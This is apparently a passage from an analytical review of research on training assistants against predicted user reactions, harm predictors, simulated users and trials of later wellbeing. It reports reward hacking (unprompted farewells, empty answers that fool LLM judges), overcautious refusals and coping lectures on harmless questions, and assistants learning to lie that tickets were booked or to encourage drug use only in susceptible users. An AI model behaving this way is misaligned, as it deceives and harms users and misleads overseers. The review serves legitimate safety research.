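The predictor held up well under this training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both increases fall within the intervals for actual hearts. The comparison is rough because the scores come from a fixed set of prompts and the hearts come from live traffic. Still, the results show no gap between prediction and outcome like the one in the worked example.

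The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, though a reward model produces that score and the percentage has no plain meaning for users. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is generous to the aggressive version. The predictor tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was appropriate, because people seldom react with a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

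### Where the farewells came from

The team read the replies and found that the assistant had started saying goodbye. One trained version answered a greeting by telling the user how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again after each further message. Both trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

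The habit came from a correlation in the training data. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Conversations that went well and ended naturally tended to produce both the farewell and the heart. The predictor learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training on its scores then led the assistant to say goodbye in conversations that had barely begun. In the worked example, the suggestion to see friends spread in the same way.

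However, the farewells account for very little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about two more replies per hundred than the baseline. Even if each of those replies received hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Han and colleagues hypothesize that a change of tone explains more. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

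One of their examples resembles the case of the lonely man. A user says that the day is going badly. The baseline reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score drops that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and moves on to a list of resources. Some people may need such a list, but a man who talks to the assistant because nobody has called all week could feel dismissed by it. The predictor would still score the reply higher if hearts tend to follow such lists.

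The live test alone could not have exposed the hacking, because the version with the most visible hacking received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies, and they acknowledge that manual inspection doesn't scale. They limited the damage by trying several weights and treating the repetitive farewells as a sign that a weight of 0.3 was too high. They also propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

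### From hearts to harm

The model predicted hearts, and hearts rose, so this was not gaming the predictor under the definition used for harm predictors. Any failure was in how well hearts measured what Meta wanted. If Meta wanted satisfaction, the pointless goodbyes suggest that part of the increase did not reflect it, but the experiment did not measure satisfaction separately, so the size of that part is unknown.

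Meta's evidence that hearts reflect something lasting was a correlation with retention. Before training, the team found that new users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The team adjusted for the number of prompts sent and images requested, but users who liked the product from the start could easily leave more hearts and also come back. The effect would also be small. If the ratio means the share of replies with a heart, the aggressive version raised it by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% even if the whole correlation were causal. The paper reports no retention figures for the three versions.

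Retention would be a poor measure of wellbeing. A man who talks to the assistant until two every morning counts as a retained user, though he may depend on it too much. An assistant that keeps saying goodbye might reduce his dependence by accident, or it might leave him on his own at a bad moment.

Hearts are also about the easiest reaction to predict. Users attach them to a particular reply, usually soon after reading it, and Meta has an enormous number of them. Han and colleagues warn that signals can be much harder to model if they are very long-term, such as retention, or have little to do with particular replies. Dependence a month later has both drawbacks. Meta's later classifier of return visits suggests how difficult this is, since its raw score sometimes predicted in the wrong direction over just six hours. The heart and return-visit results come from different designs, so the contrast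 is suggestive at best.

Hearts and harm are similar as training data in one way, because each user reacts to a single reply, whereas ordinary reward models learn from two replies to the same prompt. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether it had been preferred. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on the full pairs.

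That is encouraging for harm predictors, but the test leaves out their main difficulty. Each label recorded whether a reply had beaten another reply to the same prompt, so an easy or pleasant prompt could not make its reply look good. A month's outcome involves no such comparison, so the predictor's score for a reply can include the effects of the user's circumstances, as in the worked example.

### Coping advice for a chinchilla owner

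With other learned scores, the damage to the replies was much easier to see. Miao and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on public human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. After training against an ordinary reward model with no KL penalty, one model refused to answer a question from somebody thinking of buying a chinchilla, citing its ethical principles. It then urged the user to look after their mental health and reach out for support, and kept rewording this advice. Questions about putting out food for wild deer and about the value of cars from Japan and South Korea got similar replies.

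Presumably refusals and offers of support had often been the preferred responses in the data on harmful requests, where they were sensible. The reward model learned to score that wording highly, and training spread it to harmless questions. Of the behaviours in these experiments, this is the closest to an assistant adding "maybe call a friend" to a reply about boiling an egg. In these examples, a KL penalty was enough to restore ordinary answers about chinchillas, deer and cars.

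Miao and colleagues propose a reward model that discards more of what it reads. It compresses each reply X into a short internal description S, from which it predicts the human preference Y. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps what helps to predict the preference, and the second penalises any other detail about the reply. The weight λ sets the balance.

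The compressed descriptions also provide a way to detect hacking. The researchers collect them for replies from the model before reinforcement learning, and work out their average μ and their spread Σ. For each reply from the trained model they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

which counts a deviation as larger when it lies in a direction in which the original replies hardly varied. If those replies roughly follow a bell curve in every direction, a standard statistical table gives the chance that one of them would lie so far out. The method flags a reply when that chance is below 1%. The share of flagged replies stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, as outliers appeared. The developer can therefore watch it during a run and stop when it jumps, or subtract the distance from the reward so that the policy avoids such replies in the first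 place.

Llama 2 trained with both the new reward model and the distance penalty did better than Llama 2 trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the first model's replies 66% of the time and the second's 10%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 43% and 16%.

GPT-4 also decided which replies counted as hacked, using a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. A judge that favors the same kinds of replies as the reward model may miss mistakes they share. When a user asked the improved model an intrusive question about its sex life, it refused, lectured the user on consent and advised them to seek help. The accompanying comment praises this as a strong ethical response.

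Another reason the detector would probably work poorly with harm predictors is that it measures how much a reply differs from the old assistant's replies. Those already include "Maybe call a friend", so adding a similar line to the end of an otherwise normal answer may not look unusual. A new and better habit, such as asking the man what stops him from ringing his sister, might look more unusual.

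### Judges that explain their verdicts

The reward models discussed so far turn a reply directly into a number, called a scalar reward. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so in principle it can detect that coping advice has nothing to do with chinchillas. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, argue for using a generative reward model to train a companion chatbot. They argue that a scalar reward discards the reasoning needed to judge empathy, because a reply that one person finds warm may strike another as intrusive. They also consider scalar rewards especially easy to hack. They report that the two kinds of reward affected stability and generalisation differently.

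Their judge first infers from the conversation what the user is like and what they need at that moment. It then compares the chatbot's reply with a reference answer of middling quality, and the chatbot gets the outcome reward only if the judge rates its reply as better. The team prefers this inference to asking users because, in its view, people are often poor at describing the support they want. The annotators who wrote the original conversations checked the analyses used to train the judge. But while the chatbot is being trained, nobody checks whether the judge's inferences about the user are correct, and the judge rates only the reply, not how the user fares later.

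Zhang and colleagues' experience suggests that written reasoning alone gives little protection. They first used an existing language model to provide a second reward, for sounding human. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that fooled the judge. They concluded that general-purpose models were bad at this task and trained their own.

The new judge also needed the right training data. When the team trained it on single utterances without the surrounding conversation, it learned stylistic cues, and the resulting replies sounded human but made little sense in context. The team therefore took human conversations and replaced the last reply with one from a machine. In other examples, they swapped the final user messages of two conversations, so that a human reply no longer fitted the conversation before it. A harm predictor trained with similar swaps might learn to ignore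 advice about friends in a conversation about eggs. It would not learn whether the same advice helps a lonely man, because the advice fits his conversation well.

A judge can fail even when it has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a policy on reasoning problems, with a language model judging whether each reply matched a reference solution. The run collapsed, with replies shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the KL divergence rising sharply. The policy had learned to write only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, and the judge kept marking these replies as correct.

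The team then gave ten empty answers of this kind to a range of judges. On a benchmark of general questions, two large open models accepted them 51% and 66% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted about 10%, and two other commercial models accepted less than 1%. Newer models have since succeeded all of these judges. Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably lower the acceptance rate and sometimes raised it.

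Zhao and colleagues tried a simple repair. They took 20,000 questions from the judge's training set, had a model answer them, cut each answer down to its first sentence and labelled that sentence a wrong answer. They added these examples to the original 160,000 and trained two new judges. The smaller one almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers on any of five benchmarks, although none of the ten had appeared in its training. The larger one still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one benchmark. Accuracy on real answers did not fall, and the smaller judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used a fixed list of empty answers, which is easier to withstand than a policy that keeps searching for new ones.

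This repair worked because the researchers already knew that an opening sentence is not a solution, so they could write 20,000 correct labels in advance. To train a harm predictor the same way to treat "maybe call a friend" as an empty answer, a developer would first have to know that it is empty, and for some users it may not be.

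## Training experiments with simulated users

*RLHS*, the Princeton study that trains assistants on simulated follow-ups, argues that its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, gives an assistant no incentive to mislead anyone. If that argument also held for dependence, a developer could avoid the failure in the worked example without tracking any real users.

### Foresight and hindsight

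People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends have to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. The Princeton researchers define two values to separate the guess from the outcome. Let s be the actual state of the world and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts as someone in state z would. Then

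foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the user's beliefs about s,

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over a world model's beliefs about s.

The world model is a language model that simulates what follows from the user's decision. The assistant can change the user's beliefs by talking, because they come from z, but it cannot change the world model's beliefs as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

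Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. The right set is worth 1 to him, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. The only set in stock is not 8K. If the assistant says that it is and leaves him 90% sure, he buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is −1. If the assistant tells him the truth, he buys nothing and both values are 0. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight values and the truth if it uses hindsight values.

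This can work even when the world model is inaccurate. If it gives the set a 30% chance of being 8K, the lie has a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than 0. The paper's conclusion that the assistant has no incentive to distort the facts, even when the world model contains errors, is slightly too strong. If the world model wrongly put the chance at 70%, the lie's value would be 0.4, and training would reward whatever wording sold the set. But the assistant can only benefit from mistakes the world model already makes about televisions, because nothing it says can create new ones.

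The paper's theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If each day's benefit varies within a range of 1 and counts γ times as much as the previous day's, stopping after N days leaves an error of at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

Simulating thirty days of follow-up leaves an error of at most 0.38 out of a possible 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but up to 73 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. A month of simulated follow-up is therefore guaranteed to be enough only if later months hardly matter to the user.

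### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method in simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant saw a table of three options with their prices and eight features each, some unspecified. The user could not see the features and had to ask about them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the user, chose one option or none, and then gave its preference between two conversations. It gave this preference straight after the decision for ordinary training, and after seeing some of what followed for hindsight training. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training assistants of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

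The measure of true utility was −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement and 0 if the user chose nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

In the shopping task, a Llama 2 assistant trained on immediate ratings ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and average utility of −0.71. No user can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated users must have bought something that failed their requirement. The gap between satisfaction and utility widened steadily during training. Hindsight training produced satisfaction of 0.41 and utility of +0.18. This is a large improvement, although an assistant that persuaded every user to buy nothing would have scored 0 on utility. When the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model served as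 the world model, utility still reached +0.12, as expected from the independence argument. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight training again raised utility.

The researchers then tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. After rating the service from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. All participants then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

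| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Training on simulated outcomes had therefore produced an assistant that served real people better, and the participants' immediate ratings did not reflect the difference. However, regret here meant returning an imaginary television during the same session, rather than looking back weeks later on something that had affected one's life. The researchers could also look up the outcome in a table.

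### Dependence breaks the independence

Unlike the resolution of a television, a person's dependence can result from what an assistant says, so the independence argument seems to fail for dependence. This is an inference from the definitions above, as the Princeton team did not test an outcome of this kind.

Both values contain z, because the user's state of mind determines what they do next. This causes no trouble in the shopping task. A simulated shopper who believes a lie buys the wrong set, and the world model, which doesn't take the lie as input, gives the purchase a low score. For the man who talks to his assistant every night, the later behaviour is itself the outcome. Whether he rings a friend, gives up his choir or is still typing at two in the morning depends partly on what the assistant has said to him. The simulator therefore has to take the assistant's words as input, since otherwise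 it would give every reply the same forecast and the assistant couldn't learn which replies are better. But the simulator can then be wrong about the effects of those words, and the assistant can learn to exploit its errors.

For example, suppose the man has a 5% chance of calling somebody tonight, whether or not the assistant says "maybe call a friend". If the simulated man calls somebody 30% of the time after that line, training will make the assistant say it more often, even though it doesn't make the real man more likely to call anyone.

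The developer could hide the assistant's words from the part of the simulator that forecasts next month and show it only what the simulated user does tonight. But another part would still have to predict what the user does tonight from the assistant's words.

A world model can still check the causes of some kinds of regret without using the conversation. For example, a user may regret booking a hotel because the assistant invented its swimming pool, or missing a deadline because the assistant gave the wrong date. The world model can check both facts independently, so hindsight simulation should be better at preventing regret over false information than regret over an evening spent talking to the assistant.

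### Two users in a hundred

A simulator that is accurate for most users can still train an assistant to harm a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use in the first setting and to tell users in the second that their tickets were booked.

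Real therapy users would not all reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did to 2%. Another language model wrote a background for each user that made the susceptible 2% seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% independent. After training, the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The exact cue mattered little, since the assistant still targeted susceptible users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

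If all of those users were harmed, the overall rate would rise by at most two percentage points, which a developer who watched only the average could easily miss.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in public safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were susceptible, those tests showed no change from the original model even without the extra data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about tickets and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

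Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice and tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when such users are present, but not how common they are. The reward was also user approval rather than predicted harm, and a reasonable harm predictor would probably penalise encouraging someone to take drugs. The finding that a policy can learn which users a given kind of reply works on is still relevant to harm predictors. If a predictor is wrong only about people who already rely heavily on the assistant, the policy could learn to exploit that error, harming the people the predictor is supposed to protect.

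### Can a simulated emotion score resist gaming?

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present simulated feelings as a way to avoid reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Tencent to comfort simulated users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user writes down what the person is thinking and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The researchers call these scores verifiable because each one follows from written reasoning about the person and the conversation.

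On a benchmark of emotional support, the best version raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. But by default the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so 79.2 measures success at the task the assistant had practised. The written reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but the score can still be wrong. In its direct check for reward hacking, the team examined reply length and found that the higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. Short, formulaic expressions of comfort could still have raised the scores.

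Less reassuringly, the paper also reports that models trained without an explicit reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", which the researchers criticise for ignoring the user's particular situation. Those models still scored 61.7 and 68.3, around five times the original score, so the generic lines didn't prevent a large gain, though they may not have contributed much to it.

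Training also made praise more frequent and left advice rare. Praise may be what an upset person needs, but the reward measures only how a simulated person feels when the conversation ends. An assistant would therefore score well if the lonely man felt wonderful after every conversation, even if he gave up his choir to have more of them.

Newer work is more critical of simulated users. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, report that language models only told to act as users often accept wrong answers or reveal the right one. They argue that policies learn to exploit this permissiveness. To address this, they fine-tune the simulator on records of conversations before using it for training, a step they call calibration.

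The experiments measured accuracy on maths problems and, for document editing, BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference version. Training with an uncalibrated simulator lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a calibrated one raised it to 34.6. In maths, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the uncalibrated simulator and to 91.5% with the calibrated one.

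The fall in editing quality is consistent with exploitation, but the scores do not separate it from other possible causes. The reward depended on the final answer or document, not on the simulated user's approval, so flattering the simulator did not in itself raise the reward. In the records used for calibration, the user was played by a larger model, Qwen3-235B, not by people. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. Calibration may therefore have helped by making the simulated user in training more like the one in the tests, without making it more like a person.

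The two papers disagree about simulated users, but their measurements barely overlap. One checked reply length, and the other checked maths and editing. Neither result settles whether an assistant can exploit a simulated person's feelings.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's total reward with simulated users can differ from its total with real ones. The difference is at most

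R_max × Σ (H − i) δᵢ,

summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1. Here H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn, and δᵢ is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's and the real user's probabilities for the next message. An early mistake counts for more because it affects everything that follows. If δᵢ is the same at every turn, the limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

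That growth comes from adding up a reward at every turn. For a single outcome at the end, such as dependence, the same reasoning gives an error bound of R_max × Σ δᵢ. If δᵢ is 0.01 at each of 30 turns, the forecast could be wrong by up to 30 percentage points, though the real error could be much smaller. The false improvement in the worked example was only eight points, so the bound does not rule it out even for a simulator this close to real users.

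### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested trained assistants on people. They trained a separate copy of one 3-billion-parameter model with each of several user simulators, keeping everything else the same. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models. After each practice conversation, which had at most five turns, two other language models scored the assistant from 0 to 10.

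The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each person worked with two unlabelled assistants side by side for at least five turns, picked the better reply each time and continued from it.

People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training with that simulator produced no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the original 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and to the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%). Some participants found the role-play-trained assistant thorough but stiff, and thought it used too many bullet points.

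Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators not used to train it. The table lists the judges' scores, converted to a 0 to 100 scale, above the results with people. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

| | Original | Trained with role-play | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
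| Tested with fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Tested with another fitted simulator, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Preferred to the original by people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points when tested with the simulator it was trained with, and looked as good as the other trained assistant. In tests with the fitted simulators, the two assistants' scores differed by about ten points, and people also preferred the one that scored higher. Testing with a different simulator was therefore useful for comparing the two trained assistants.

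Testing with new simulators was less useful for deciding whether training had helped at all. The role-play-trained assistant still gained 12 points with simulators it had not trained with, although people had no detectable preference for it over the original. One possible reason is that the same judges scored every row, so changing the simulated user did not change the judges' preferences. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, a different set of judges gave this assistant only a small advantage over the original, with a win rate of 55.4%, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fitted simulator.

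Making the role-play more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, starting with a real user's opening message raised the win rate over the original to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. Using a larger and more capable role-playing model brought no significant further gain. A larger fitted simulator did help, and the assistant trained with it had a win rate of 75.0%, compared with 67.9% for the smallest. Data about real users seems to have helped more than a more capable role-playing model.

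This is only partly encouraging for a harm predictor. WildChat records what people typed but not how they were a month later, so a simulator fitted to it might imitate the lonely man's messages well and still have no basis for forecasting whether he becomes dependent. The human study also measured only immediate preferences about writing.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from real people. They had 451 people and 31 simulators work with the same AI agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order.

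The researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare users' behaviour: their communication style and how they release information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rate and users' ratings of the service. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It came close to people in reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but not in communication style (45.1 against 87.4).

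The simulated users were generally too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas a person would complain. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. In the invented simulator, the lonely man takes advice 30% of the time. If simulated users are also too cooperative about advice, which this study didn't test, forecasts based on them will overestimate the effect of suggesting that he see friends.

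When simulating users, GPT-5.1 also overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale, and their ratings of how human the agent seemed by 55%. A simulator that understated everyone's regret by the same amount would do no harm in training, because the error would cancel when the developer compared two replies. The error could do harm if it depended on a reply's wording, for example if praise cheered a simulated user too easily. Zhou and colleagues used only one agent, so their comparisons cannot show whether the error varies between assistants.

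Their results also complicate the case for fitted simulators. UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on WildChat users much as Suh and colleagues' simulator was, scored 62.0, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 69.5. The tasks may explain some of this, since a simulated airline customer has to relay assigned details accurately, which WildChat users were not doing. Suh and colleagues also measured something different, the quality of the assistant trained with the simulator, whereas the index measures how closely a simulator resembles people. A simulator could do better on one measure than on the other.

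None of these experiments measured dependence or followed anyone for weeks. To fit a simulator to dependence, as Suh and colleagues fitted theirs to conversation, a developer would need records of how people fared later. If those records came from a single assistant, the simulator could be wrong in the same way as the predictor in the worked example.

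## Trials with people: which assistant behaviour changes later outcomes

A harm predictor used as a reward has to estimate how changing the assistant's behaviour affects what later happens to the user. Researchers can measure such effects with randomised trials, but could not with the old records in the worked example. If they randomly assign each person to an assistant, the groups have roughly the same share of people without friends, so a later difference between the groups comes from the assistant or from chance. Several trials have done this since 2025, and some followed people for weeks.

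### Liking an assistant and wanting it

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, which they multiplied by a dose, λ. At λ = +1 the model was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. An instruction in the prompt would have been simpler but less reliable. When simulated users tried to talk the models out of their style, the style scores of instructed models dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while those of the steered model hardly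 moved.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the assistants a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between groups. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation, and 86.5% of them answered a survey about a month later.

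Kirk and colleagues wanted to distinguish liking, the pleasure people take in something, from wanting, the urge to go on with it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can diverge. They measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the assistant was. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

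The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) differed from the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| Sad that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 points |
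| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones, so most of the initial gap in liking disappeared. Sadness at the end of the week rose in all groups, slightly faster with warmer assistants. Most of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less and less understood over time.

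Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one more person would follow this pattern, an increase of about four percentage points.

The health measures combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Warmth had no discernible effect on these measures. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy group improved while the personal group stayed the same, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

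Sadness at the end of a study is only a possible early sign of dependence. The researchers set the length and number of the conversations and paid people to take part, so the trial couldn't show whether a warm assistant would keep people up late talking to it.

The effect of warmth on a harm predictor's score would therefore depend heavily on which label the developer chose. A predictor trained on first-day ratings would score warmth as less harmful, one trained on sadness at parting would score it as more harmful, and one trained on the health questionnaires should show no difference.

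### When more warmth means less attachment

Liking, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as λ = 0.28, a little below the peak.

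A predictor that assumes warmth has a steady effect on attachment can get the direction of that effect wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average attachment is 40 at λ = 0, 42 at λ = 0.5 and 40 again at λ = 1. A developer's records come from assistants between 0.5 and 1, where warmer replies go with less attachment, so the predictor learns to associate warmth with lower attachment. The developer then uses it to train an assistant that starts at λ = 0.28. As training makes the assistant warmer, predicted attachment falls, but actual attachment rises until λ reaches 0.5.

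Records from assistants with λ between 0 and 0.5 would give the predictor the right direction for this assistant, but it would then forecast attachment of 44 at λ = 1, where the true figure is 40. Fitting a curve helps only if the records cover both sides of the peak.

Sorting assistants into crude categories can also hide an effect. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their assistant. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but also fairly common with the coldest. When the researchers compared all the warm versions with all the cold ones, they found no significant difference. A predictor that used only those two categories would miss the pattern too.

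The effects also varied over time. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking assistant had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations did. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and varied whether the model knew anything about them. Changes in how close, competent and useful people found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. A predictor that receives only the latest conversation cannot distinguish the first day from the twentieth unless the text indicates which it is.

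### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether an assistant helps people who act on its advice. They gave 2,302 UK residents a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

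By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the second survey the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), so advice on a real problem had no detectable benefit over a chat about hobbies.

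Records from the advice groups alone would have given a different impression, because people who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. A predictor trained on those records would learn that followed advice goes with better outcomes, and a policy trained against it would learn to give advice that people follow. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Readiness to change would then confound the comparison, as friends did in the worked example.

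Following the advice may still have improved people's wellbeing. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by only 16 percentage points, so if following it added 0.11 to a person's wellbeing, the group average would rise by less than 0.02, which is too little for this trial to detect. But the result does mean that uptake can't be treated as proof of benefit. It applies only to fairly safe advice, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

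Giving the assistant personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the second survey was also slightly higher than with unpersonalised advice, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), but people who received personalised advice did no better than the control group.

### Agreement and other relationships

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, has a clearer effect on how people treat each other, at least in the short term. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of chat. The assistant either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

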